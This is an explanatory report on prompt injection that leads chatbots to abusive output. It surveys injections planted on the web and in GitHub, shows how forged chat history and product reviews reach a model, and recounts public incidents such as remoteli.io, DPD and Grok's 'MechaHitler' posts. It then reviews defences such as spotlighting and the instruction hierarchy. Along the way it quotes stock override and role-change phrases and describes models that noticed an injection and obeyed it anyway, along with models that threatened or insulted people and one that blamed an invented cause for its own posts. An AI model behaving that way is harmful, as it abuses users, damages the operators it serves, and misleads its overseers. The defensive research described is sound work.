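*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different attack from prompt injection, despite the similar name. Some chatbots are periodically retrained on their conversations with users, and in this study the attacker's software posed as users and sent them abusive messages. After retraining, the two main chatbots in the study, DD-BART and BlenderBot, could be toxic to people who had done nothing to provoke it. Because the attack changed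 the model itself, the input didn't need to contain an instruction when the victim used the chatbot. A shop that never retrains its chatbot on customers' messages isn't exposed to this attack, but could still be vulnerable to prompt injection through a hostile review.

### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have put a request for abuse in external text, given it to a reasoning model and scored the reply for toxicity. One may exist in a system card or a workshop paper, but the better-known studies each lack at least one of these parts. The toxicity audit tested reasoning models but used no external text. The studies with abusive injected goals used older or smaller models that didn't reason. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested planted documents in realistic collections, but with goals such as fixed answers, phishing and running code.

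A recent study by Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, comes fairly close to measuring toxic output under prompt injection. They had one model pressure three small reasoning models in 450 long conversations and graded the trace and the visible reply separately at every turn, which let them find cases where a model recognised a violation in its trace but committed it anyway in its reply. In some conversations, the model settled on an unsafe reply and repeated it until the end. However, the conversations were about hazardous information rather than abuse, and the pressure came from the other model rather than from a document.

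Their grading method would suit a test of the kettle chatbot because it could distinguish a model that never noticed the hostile review from one that noticed it and insulted the customer anyway. One of their three models, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen 7B, was also in the toxicity audit, so testing it on reviews that ask for insults would take fairly little extra work. In the audit, it was less toxic than its chat counterpart under all three kinds of prompt.

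The same test would need far more attempts on the newest models. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra followed about 2 in 1,000 indirect injections. If one in ten of those produced a toxic reply, a tester would need around 5,000 attempts to expect one such reply, and many times more to compare two models.

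## Surveys of injected text on the web and of exposed chatbots

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the injections themselves. Other teams have searched the web for injections that site owners, job seekers and scammers planted, and sorted them by purpose. A separate study examined small websites with chatbots like the one in the kettle example, and checked whether customer reviews reach the model.

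### What people planted in 2024

*Indirect prompt injection in the real world* (2024), published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a search for stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" on the open web and in Kaspersky's own collections of scam pages and emails. The search found just under a thousand pages with such wording. The researchers sorted the real injections into four groups.

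Job seekers hid praise of themselves in online CVs. Companies told search chatbots to recommend their products. Artists and others who object to AI put protest instructions on their pages, usually in plain sight because they were mostly addressing human readers. In the fourth group, which Securelist calls "injection as insult", social media users answered suspected bots with the stock phrase and a silly request, such as a poem about tangerines. Nobody in this group asked a model to insult anyone, but the phrase became so familiar that people began using it to taunt each other in arguments.

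Kaspersky found no spam or scam pages that used injection for malicious purposes. Securelist warned that outsiders can embarrass a company by getting its marketing bot to make quite radical statements, but none of the four groups contains an example.

### Counting injections across 1.2 billion addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang estimated how common injections are. They used 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases to search for by collecting known attack phrases from earlier research and reports and swapping in alternative verbs and nouns.

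The search produced 27,860 matches. More than half were tutorials, news stories, source code and other text that only mentioned such phrases. Manual review left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (roughly, websites), or about ten injections per million URLs. Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These bring the total to 15,387 but can't be included in the rate, because they searched only for servers that matched the phrases.

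The true rate is probably higher, because the search could miss injections in other languages, in images, in disguised spelling or on pages behind a login. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a clean page. The search might also have missed the pineapple review from the kettle shop, since its author asked for an extra sentence and never told the model to ignore anything.

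Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, and they advise defenders to look for this pattern first. That figure may be too high, because many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions", which favoured that kind of injection.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Others were in comments in the page's code, or in text that was tiny, covered up or the same colour as the background. The injections also tended to last. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

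Site operators were responsible for 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 18% were in third-party listings such as job adverts. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from people commenting on forums, blogs and similar pages, the group to which the kettle review would belong. These 220 appeared on 127 pages, or roughly one URL in nine million.

### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections with similar meanings and then labelled each group's aims by hand, without using a fixed list. The table covers all 15,387 injections, but its numbers add up to more than that because one injection can have several aims.

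| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly with garbage output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion and reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Job candidates only (part of the row above) | 48 | 23 |
| Stealing data or secrets | 13 | 10 |

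The study has no category for insults, harassment or other offensive output, so it gives no figure for them. The most common template is a request for random numbers, and another injection is a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. Some injection writers are rude to the model (one tells scrapers to get lost), but that is different from asking the model to be rude to its user.

The closest match is a set of 32 injections, found on eight pages, that are meant to remove the model's restrictions. According to one, the model is now a virtual character, free of guidelines and morals, and may say anything. An instruction like that contains no request for abuse, but it might make a later one more likely to succeed.

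A large cluster of requests for abuse would probably have received its own label, but a few such requests could easily be among the 2,632 injections with no clear purpose. Khodayari and colleagues have published the injection texts with their labels, so another team could search them for requests for abuse with fairly little effort.

The low number may also reflect who writes most injections. A site operator annoyed by scrapers has a reason to waste their time, but little reason to make an assistant insult people interested in the site. Someone with a grudge against a shop does have a reason to do that, and would probably submit the injection through a review or comment form. The survey found few injections in comments and would have missed many that don't use a stock phrase.

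### Other surveys from 2026

Google also scanned Common Crawl and published the results in April as *AI threats in the wild* (2026). It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results and then checked them by hand. The categories include pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion, deterring AI agents, data theft and destruction. One prank was an invisible instruction that told assistants to change their conversational tone. Google considers it harmless, but the same method could deliver an instruction to be hostile.

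The malicious category in Google's scan for injected web text grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no underlying counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. The scan also left out most social media.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used data collected by the company's products for *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The most common aim of the injected text was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). In the most elaborate case, a scam advert for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in use.

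Unit 42 also describes pages designed to trigger an assistant's safety filters so that it refuses to process them. A site owner could presumably use offensive text for this, but the intended result would be a refusal rather than abusive output.

Security companies have mostly looked for theft and fraud. Forcepoint reported ten injections with aims such as financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani calls a browser AI that can only summarise "low-risk". That makes sense if the worry is money or files, but an attacker who wants to insult someone can do it through a summary alone.

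### CVs and code repositories

Injection is far more common where authors expect a model to read their text and stand to gain from influencing it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 CVs, or about 1%, which the researchers consider a conservative estimate. That is roughly a thousand times the rate per URL on the web. Most CVs are in recruiters' private systems, so the web survey's 48 injections for job candidates are a poor measure of how common injection is in job applications.

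GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, is more like product reviews, because anyone with an account can report a bug and many projects have an AI agent read the reports. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that people can't see but an agent receives. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI, two thirds of which came from projects coordinating their own agents.

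Only 43 items were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. In 19, the attackers wanted the agent's secrets. In 16, they wanted the agent to do something on the side, such as giving their projects a star, and in eight they wanted to fake the agent's verdict. No attacker asked for abuse. This is slightly better evidence than the web survey's, because Nakibly and Babo list every attack with its goal.

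They searched for hidden text because searching GitHub for stock phrases had worked badly. In a trial with 3,721 phrases, 116 of the last 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. But a search for hidden text would miss hostile product reviews, which are normally visible. No survey so far has used a method suited to finding them.

### How often the planted text works

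Counting planted injections does not show how often they succeed, so Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 differently worded injections from their collection. They had 13 models summarise the page containing each one, in four formats, for a total of 5,200 attempts.

The models obeyed in 81 attempts, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% with plain text and 1.1% with the page's HTML code. Small models given plain text obeyed 8% of the time. Khodayari and colleagues think the code helps a model recognise that a passage was hidden. But the code also made the input much longer, and about a fifth of the HTML attempts ended in an error, so the models had no chance to obey in those attempts.

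The test included each wording only once, even if it appeared on many pages, so 1.6% isn't the share of planted injections that would work. The test is also a poor guide to how often requests for abuse would work, as is a test with pineapples.

Several of the 13 models can reason before they answer, but Khodayari and colleagues don't record whether those models did so in these tests. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Dong and colleagues found similar behavior in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B.

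Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks on five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

### Chatbots that let visitors rewrite the conversation

A small business usually adds a chatbot to its website by installing a ready-made plugin that connects the site to a model from a company such as OpenAI. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 snapshot and on 17,474 by April 2025. When the researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

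Eight chatbot plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, let visitors forge the conversation history. The visitor's browser sends all or part of the history with every new message, and the plugin passes it to the model without checking that it is genuine. A visitor with some technical skill can therefore edit what the chatbot said earlier. Seven of the eight plugins also let the visitor add a fake system message, which the model treats as coming from the developer.

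Kaya and colleagues asked the chatbots on 300 live sites to reveal their system prompts. A plain request worked 1% of the time and a forged system message 56%. They also tested their own copy of a shop chatbot that sold water bottles. With a loosely worded system prompt, five OpenAI models wrote code in 49 of 50 attempts when the request came in a forged system message, and in none when it came in an ordinary message. Overall, they estimate that forging makes unwanted behaviour three to eight times easier to elicit.

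This is direct injection, so any abusive output goes to the user who prompted it, and the shop would be harmed if that user shared a screenshot. The figure of 8,000 sites is also out of date, because the most widely used plugin, installed on about half of them, had a fix by December 2024.

### How a product review reaches the model

Indirect injection is the bigger danger for customers. Fifteen of the 17 plugins have tools that collect text from the shop's website, so the owner doesn't have to write answers by hand. These tools visit each product page, remove most of its structure and keep the visible text. The shop's description and its customers' reviews become one text, with no record of who wrote which part.

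The plugin then typically stores the text in overlapping pieces and adds those that best match a customer's question to the model's input. Naming the kettle in a review makes a match more likely. A hostile review can remain stored and affect one customer after another. Most of the plugins don't show the shop owner which text the model received, so an owner who saw the insult would not see what caused it.

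To see how often this happens, Kaya and colleagues took 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, 36 of which displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. Without planting any text, they asked each of the 36 chatbots questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen gave details that were only in the reviews, so at least 13 of the 100 chatbots were reading customers' text. The real number may be higher, since the researchers asked at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers. The sample was also small and limited to one plugin, so it is weak evidence about other shops.

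The plugins make a chatbot more likely to obey instructions in the reviews it reads, because of the role they give the collected text. Only one of the 15 plugins adds the text as tool output, the role with the least authority. Seven add it to the developer's system instructions, and those seven were on about three quarters of the sites in the study.

Kaya and colleagues tested the difference on their copy of the water bottle shop. A comment on a product page told the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. A simulated customer then asked an innocent question about the product. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded with a loosely worded system prompt and no markers around the collected text.

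| Model | Text added to the system prompt | Text added as tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |

In total, 44 of 110 attempts succeeded when the plugin added the comment to the system prompt, compared with 14 when it added the comment as tool output. The reasoning model o4-mini always obeyed the comment in the system prompt but never obeyed it as tool output. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, still obeyed half the time when the comment was tool output. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, was also vulnerable, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the high success rates. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more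 capable models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains, including a stranger's comment.

The attacker in this test wanted an advert, which a model has little reason to refuse. But the result affects how to interpret the toxicity audit by Kini and colleagues, who put their requests for abusive output in the system prompt. Seven of these plugins would also put a reviewer's text there, although the shop's own instructions would be there too.

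## Incidents in which chatbots turned abusive after reading other people's text

Several chatbots have become abusive in public after reading what strangers wrote, although the surveys found no clear case of planted text that asked for abuse. In some incidents, a stranger had planted an instruction. In others, the developer had told the chatbot to match the tone of whatever it read, or the chatbot picked up something offensive from a page that contained no instruction. Only incidents with a planted instruction count as prompt injection in the usual sense, and defences against injection would do little about the other causes.

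| Incident | Text behind the output | What pushed the chatbot towards abuse | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| remoteli.io bot, September 2022 | Strangers' tweets | Instructions in the tweets | Yes |
| DPD chatbot, January 2024 | A customer's messages | The customer's own request | No |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Posts in the same thread | The developer's instruction to match their tone | Mostly not |
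| Grok 4, July 2025 | Web search results | No instruction, only a meme | No |
| Grok on X, August 2026 | Users' profiles | Users' requests to repeat the profiles | Probably not |

### Strangers take over a jobs bot

Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot built on GPT-3. When people tweeted at it, the bot answered with cheerful remarks about remote work. In September 2022, days after Goodside's examples spread, Twitter users found they could tell the bot to ignore its instructions and write something else, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). Hundreds of people tried it, and the bot shut down.

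The bot's tweets ranged from silly to threatening. Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot* reports that the bot falsely confessed to causing the Challenger space shuttle disaster and threatened the US president. The Decoder, an AI news site, considered some of the tweets serious enough violations of Twitter's rules to justify a ban.

The bot threatened the president unless he supported remote work. Users had also got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond to each tweet with a positive attitude to remote work, speaking as "we". The bot was apparently following instructions from both its developer and the stranger who wrote the tweet. It was only supposed to comment on the tweet, but it treated the tweet as further instructions, which is prompt injection by any of the definitions in use.

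The remoteli.io incident was also direct injection, since the people who wrote the tweets were the bot's users. Willison told Ars Technica that if only the person using a tool sees its output, the worst likely result is an embarrassing screenshot. But this bot replied in public under the company's name, so anyone on Twitter could read the threats.

GPT-3 did not reason before answering and had little training against abuse, so little could stop the bot once it started following a stranger's instruction. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo. Remoteli.io does not seem to have publicly explained the shutdown or announced a fix.

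### A customer who asked for the swearing

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, could not get its chatbot to help him find a parcel. He asked it to write a poem criticising DPD and then to swear, and it did both (University of Sydney, 2026). He had also told it to exaggerate its hatred of the company, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. One of his posts about the exchange got 800,000 views in 24 hours.

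DPD told the BBC that it had used AI in its chat successfully for several years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. The company disabled the AI part of the chatbot and began updating it, but did not explain what the earlier update had changed. That update might have removed a rule about language from the system prompt or switched the chatbot to a model that was easier to manipulate.

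The DPD chatbot read only the customer's own messages, so no third party could have steered it. It was right to treat the customer's request as an instruction, but it was supposed to act on it only within limits, and those limits failed. Rossi and colleagues classify jailbreaks as direct injection, so they might still count the case if DPD had a rule against swearing. But Beauchamp made his request openly, without impersonating the developer, and the chatbot complied.

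DPD's chatbot therefore failed only by writing abuse when asked to. If DPD had used it to process public reviews that week, a hostile reviewer would only have needed to get it to follow an instruction in a review, because it already swore on request. The case predates OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, so that kind of reasoning played no part in it.

Companies can't easily blame their software for such output. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had given a customer false advice about a policy, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. According to the University of Sydney, a tribunal disagreed and held the company responsible for what the chatbot wrote. The case concerned false advice, not abuse, but a shop whose chatbot insulted customers could expect the tribunal's reasoning to be used against it.

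### Grok and the instruction to match the tone

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly in the thread. Grok's input can include other posts in the thread, which anyone may have written.

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a videogame version of him. One group of replies began with a screenshot of a woman in a video. Grok wrongly identified her as the owner of an account that had celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. The fact-checking site PolitiFact describes the account as a troll account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods. Several users pointed out the mistake,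 and Grok sometimes conceded it. According to CBS News, Grok then made further antisemitic remarks, in some cases later in the same conversation.

Users sought some of the abuse, so not all of it came from misreading a troll. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into endorsing mass murder and that other users asked it for violent sexual stories. Beauchamp also sought abusive output, but Grok's answers were public and sometimes about real people.

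NPR traced the behaviour to an update over the preceding weekend, when xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line that Tuesday, the day of the posts. Musk gave a different explanation the next day, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which puts most of the blame on the users.

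xAI gave a third account late that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. To find the culprits, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which one removes parts of a system and checks whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

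The timing gives xAI's account some support. The line about political incorrectness had been in the prompt since the weekend, but the worst of the trouble came within hours of the Monday night update. This is not conclusive, because both sets of instructions were active on Tuesday, when the troll's posts about the floods were also circulating. Alex Mahadevan, an expert quoted by PolitiFact, blames the line about political incorrectness and stresses that one sentence in a prompt can change how a chatbot responds to everyone. Ablation is the right way to settle this question, but xAI published its conclusions without the results, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed.

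xAI deleted posts, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, which amounts to an output filter. In the revised prompt, according to The Decoder, xAI told Grok to trust its own knowledge and values and to assume that the media and X are biased.

It is unclear whether the model reasoned before it posted. One reply named Grok 3 as the model, which users could run with or without a thinking mode, but a chatbot's statement about its own version is weak evidence. xAI's explanation was about the prompt, not a reasoning trace.

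### Can there be an injection without an instruction?

The reports describe the troll's posts as hateful remarks, not as orders to a chatbot. Grok's developer had instructed it to reflect the tone of such posts. If prompt injection means obeying text that a model was only supposed to read, then a reply that merely copied the hostility of its thread was not prompt injection.

Pandya and colleagues define injection more broadly. Their formula requires only that the attacker's text, combined with the trusted instruction, produce the output the attacker wants. A troll who posted hateful remarks to get hateful replies from Grok would meet that condition without writing any commands. By their definition, xAI's own prompt was the weakness the troll exploited.

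The narrower definition is more useful here because it fits how the problem was fixed. If xAI had trained Grok to ignore every command in other people's posts, Grok would still have copied their tone, because xAI, which it was supposed to obey, had told it to. xAI had to remove its own instruction. A kettle shop that tells its chatbot to match the mood of its reviews would face the same problem, even if no reviewer tried to attack the chatbot.

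The prompt also seems to have weakened Grok's refusals. Prompts that openly called for toxic text had a similar effect in Kini and colleagues' audit. xAI's instructions were milder. They called for bluntness and engagement but not abuse, which Grok picked up from the thread.

Tone-matching would be even riskier among agents that read one another's posts. If two agents were instructed to match tone, one hostile post could start an exchange in which each agent kept matching the other's hostility. Nobody would have to request anything after the first post, and neither agent's developer would see an attack in its input.

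### A meme comes back through the search engine

A different Grok fault appeared within a week. On 13 July 2025 Goodside posted that Grok 4 Heavy, a version costing US$300 a month, gave its surname as Hitler. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) includes his post.

According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduced on 15 July, Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet when someone asked for one. It found a viral meme about the name Grok had given itself on 8 July and repeated the name. Tech Edition adds that xAI pointed to news coverage of the earlier scandal. In less than a week, an older model's output had become external text that a newer model read as input.

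Nobody planted this text for Grok 4 to find, and as far as xAI's account shows, it contained no instruction. The user wanted a surname. This was not prompt injection even by Pandya and colleagues' definition, because no attacker had a target output in mind. It looks more like an ordinary retrieval mistake, such as a chatbot repeating a reviewer's false claim that a kettle leaks, except that the subject of this false claim made the answer offensive.

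Of the five incidents, this is the only one that clearly involved a reasoning model. xAI's description of a second fault suggests how reasoning could contribute. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. When asked for its surname, it may similarly have reasoned that it had none and then searched for one, where a simpler chatbot would have replied that it had none. But reasoning also gives the model a chance to notice that its source is a joke about a scandal. xAI did not publish the reasoning traces for the surname answers, so it's unclear whether Grok 4 considered this.

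xAI responded by changing the system prompt. For questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, it told Grok not to trust third-party sources on the web and X, and to avoid searching them. It later added the words "even when asked". Willison also points to a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

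The rule about identity works only because a developer can write down in advance who Grok is. A developer can't do the same for customers' opinions of a product, so a chatbot has to rely on external text to summarise reviews. The rule would therefore prevent another surname incident, but it would not protect Grok from offensive claims about anyone else.

### Text hidden in profiles, August 2026

In August 2026, Grok posted text that falsely accused Elon Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination. IBTimes UK reported that users had apparently got it to repeat text they had put in their own X profiles. The outlet's follow-up was headlined *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

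That explanation came from the chatbot, not the company. When users asked Grok to account for its posts, its replies attributed them to prompt injection and described the accusation as a system error with no evidence behind it, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a report by Futurism. The accusation did lack evidence, but Grok's diagnosis deserves little weight. A language model keeps no record of why it wrote an earlier post. It generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and "prompt injection" is a likely phrase in a discussion of a chatbot behaving badly.

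The reported facts don't fit the label "prompt injection" well. A user asked Grok to repeat text from a profile, and Grok did. The instruction came from the user's request, and the profile was only material to copy. Grok's failure was publishing the text without objecting to its content, which makes the case closer to DPD's than to remoteli.io's. It would have been an injection if the profile had contained orders to Grok and Grok had carried them out when someone asked an innocent question.

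Putting the text in a profile probably helped because a check on the user's request would have found nothing offensive. Other people reading the thread would also have seen a harmless question followed by a violent statement in Grok's name, which makes a more striking screenshot than one showing a user asking Grok to repeat a threat. It is unclear whether the model reasoned before replying or what the company changed afterwards.

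### Why the incidents don't give a rate

All five cases became news because the output was public or a user posted it. Four took place on one social network or involved a chatbot built for it, and three involved a single company's product. If a shop's chatbot insulted a customer because of a hostile kettle review, the customer might complain to the shop or just leave, and no reporter would hear of it. News coverage therefore can't show whether such incidents are very rare or fairly common.

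Even for the best-documented case, calculating a rate would require knowing how many replies Grok wrote during those 16 hours and how many were abusive. As a hypothetical example, 200 abusive replies would be 1% of 20,000 replies but 0.01% of two million, and the screenshots would look the same. The count should also separate replies to people who were trying to provoke Grok from replies to people who were not, because only the second group resembles the kettle shop's customers.

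The causes are uncertain too, because outsiders mostly rely on the operators' explanations. DPD blamed an update, and xAI blamed old code. In May 2025, Grok kept raising a false claim about genocide in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to NPR. These explanations may all be true, and a developer could reasonably decide to test for abuse after every change. But a company also has a reason to prefer such explanations, since it can reverse a bad update but not a model's tendency to be easily provoked.

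The incidents don't show whether reasoning made abuse more likely either. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay made racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours of its release, because Twitter users baited it. Microsoft took it down and apologised. Tay came out years before GPT-3, so a chatbot can turn abusive in public without reasoning or even a large language model. Grok 4 did reason, but nobody has published a test that puts the same surname question to a matching model with search but without reasoning.

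Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another news report. Engadget reproduces the lines that xAI blamed for the July 2025 posts. Researchers could add these lines to the system prompt of an open model, have it reply to the same hostile and friendly threads with thinking on and off, and score the replies for toxicity. Removing one line at a time would also test xAI's explanation.

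## Defences built into the model and its prompt

xAI changed Grok's system prompt after both of its July 2025 incidents. The prompt is the easiest part of a chatbot to change, and anyone who runs one can do it. Retraining a model or altering its internal workings requires access to the model itself, which a shop that rents one from OpenAI or Google doesn't have. Most defences of either kind try to stop the model from obeying external text. Few affect whether the model will write abuse once it has obeyed.

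### Warnings in the prompt

A developer can tell the model not to follow instructions in the material it reads. Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) by having older OpenAI models summarise documents containing injections. The warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It helped text-davinci-003, an earlier model, somewhat more, but many attacks still worked.

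Reasoning could help a model remember such a warning, and Wu and colleagues attributed much of the benefit they saw from longer thinking to an explicit rule. One of the role-confusion paper's authors got a less encouraging result in a small test, which repeated the imitated-reasoning attack with a system prompt telling the model to watch for manipulative messages, especially fake reasoning. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% against gpt-oss-20b, and fell from 97% to 92% against gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% against o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning traces but still failed to recognise the imitation. The author took this as a sign that they misperceive the text rather than disregard the hierarchy. The attack came from the user, so the result may not apply to instructions in reviews.

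A warning worked much better in tests at Google DeepMind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) planted text in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 leak the user's passport number. Their most effective attack, TAP, used a language model to keep rewriting the injection. Adding a warning after the calendar text, at the very end of the input, cut TAP's success rate from 100% to 10.8%, even though they ran TAP against the defended model.

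A description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the calendar text, helped much less than the successful warning. Shi and colleagues see position as the main difference, but the successful warning also named the harm by telling the model not to reveal private information. That instruction could get in the way of an email assistant whose user wants it to send a passport number to a travel agent. A shop would lose little by adding a line after the reviews that forbids insulting the customer. This line would address the second failure, because it rules out abuse no matter who asks for it. The closest test is the ban on toxic content in the audit by Kini and colleagues, but that ban was in the system prompt and no external text followed it.

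### Marking external text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, changes the external text so that the model can tell it apart from the rest of the prompt. The simplest version, delimiting, puts a marker before and after the text and tells the model never to obey anything in between. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so a review might read "boils^fast^but^the^lid^is^loose". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads. In each case, the system prompt explains the change.

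Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to summarise the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model had to answer questions about the documents, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding.

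Delimiters mark only the edges of a passage, and an attacker who knows the closing marker can fake it. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, which marks the whole passage and also changes how it sounds. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a passage's source mostly from how it sounds, and a datamarked review doesn't read much like a customer's question. That may be why datamarking works better than a tag, but checking this would require a role probe on spotlighted text.

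Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tasks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse because it often decoded the text incorrectly, while GPT-4 mostly handled the encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

The keyword attacks were simple, and spotlighting did worse against stronger ones. Shi and colleagues put special tokens throughout the external text, much as datamarking does, and found that this stopped few of the attacks they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. Microsoft still made spotlighting part of Prompt Shields, its injection defence for developers. Spotlighting addresses only the first failure, so a model that writes insults when a user asks for them will still do so.

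### Training a model to rank instructions

The instruction hierarchy began as a training method. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, a lower-ranking instruction is compatible with the higher-ranking one. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

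For web pages, researchers trained the model to ignore every instruction. They trained an attacker model to insert instructions into search results, then taught the main model to give the same answer as it had before the insertion. For tasks such as summarising, they generated answers with a warning in the system prompt, discarded those in which the injection had worked, and trained the model on the rest without the warning. This teaches the model to behave as if the warning were always there.

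Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. As a side effect, the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

OpenAI has since developed the method further. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the hierarchy as a rule about sets of replies. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and go down the ranking from the system to the developer, the user and the tools. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, then

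Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the kettle shop example, the developer asks for a friendly tone and the customer asks about the reviews, so the model can only reply with a friendly summary of them. A review that asks the model to insult the customer changes nothing, because a friendly summary can't include insults. But it can end by praising pineapples, so the rule, taken literally, lets the model follow a review that asks for this unless the developer has also told it to ignore instructions in reviews. In theory, then, the hierarchy protects better against requests for insults than against requests to praise pineapples, as long as the prompt mentions tone.

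Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on tasks with simple rules, such as using the word "kiwi", keeping a PIN secret or not swearing. An attacker model without safety guardrails wrote a message that conflicted with the rule, tried it on the model being trained and revised it after seeing the result. A short Python program checked whether the model had kept the rule. They avoided using language models as judges because a judge's mistakes can be exploited during training. In one example, a judge counted the attack as a success even though the model had kept to the required format.

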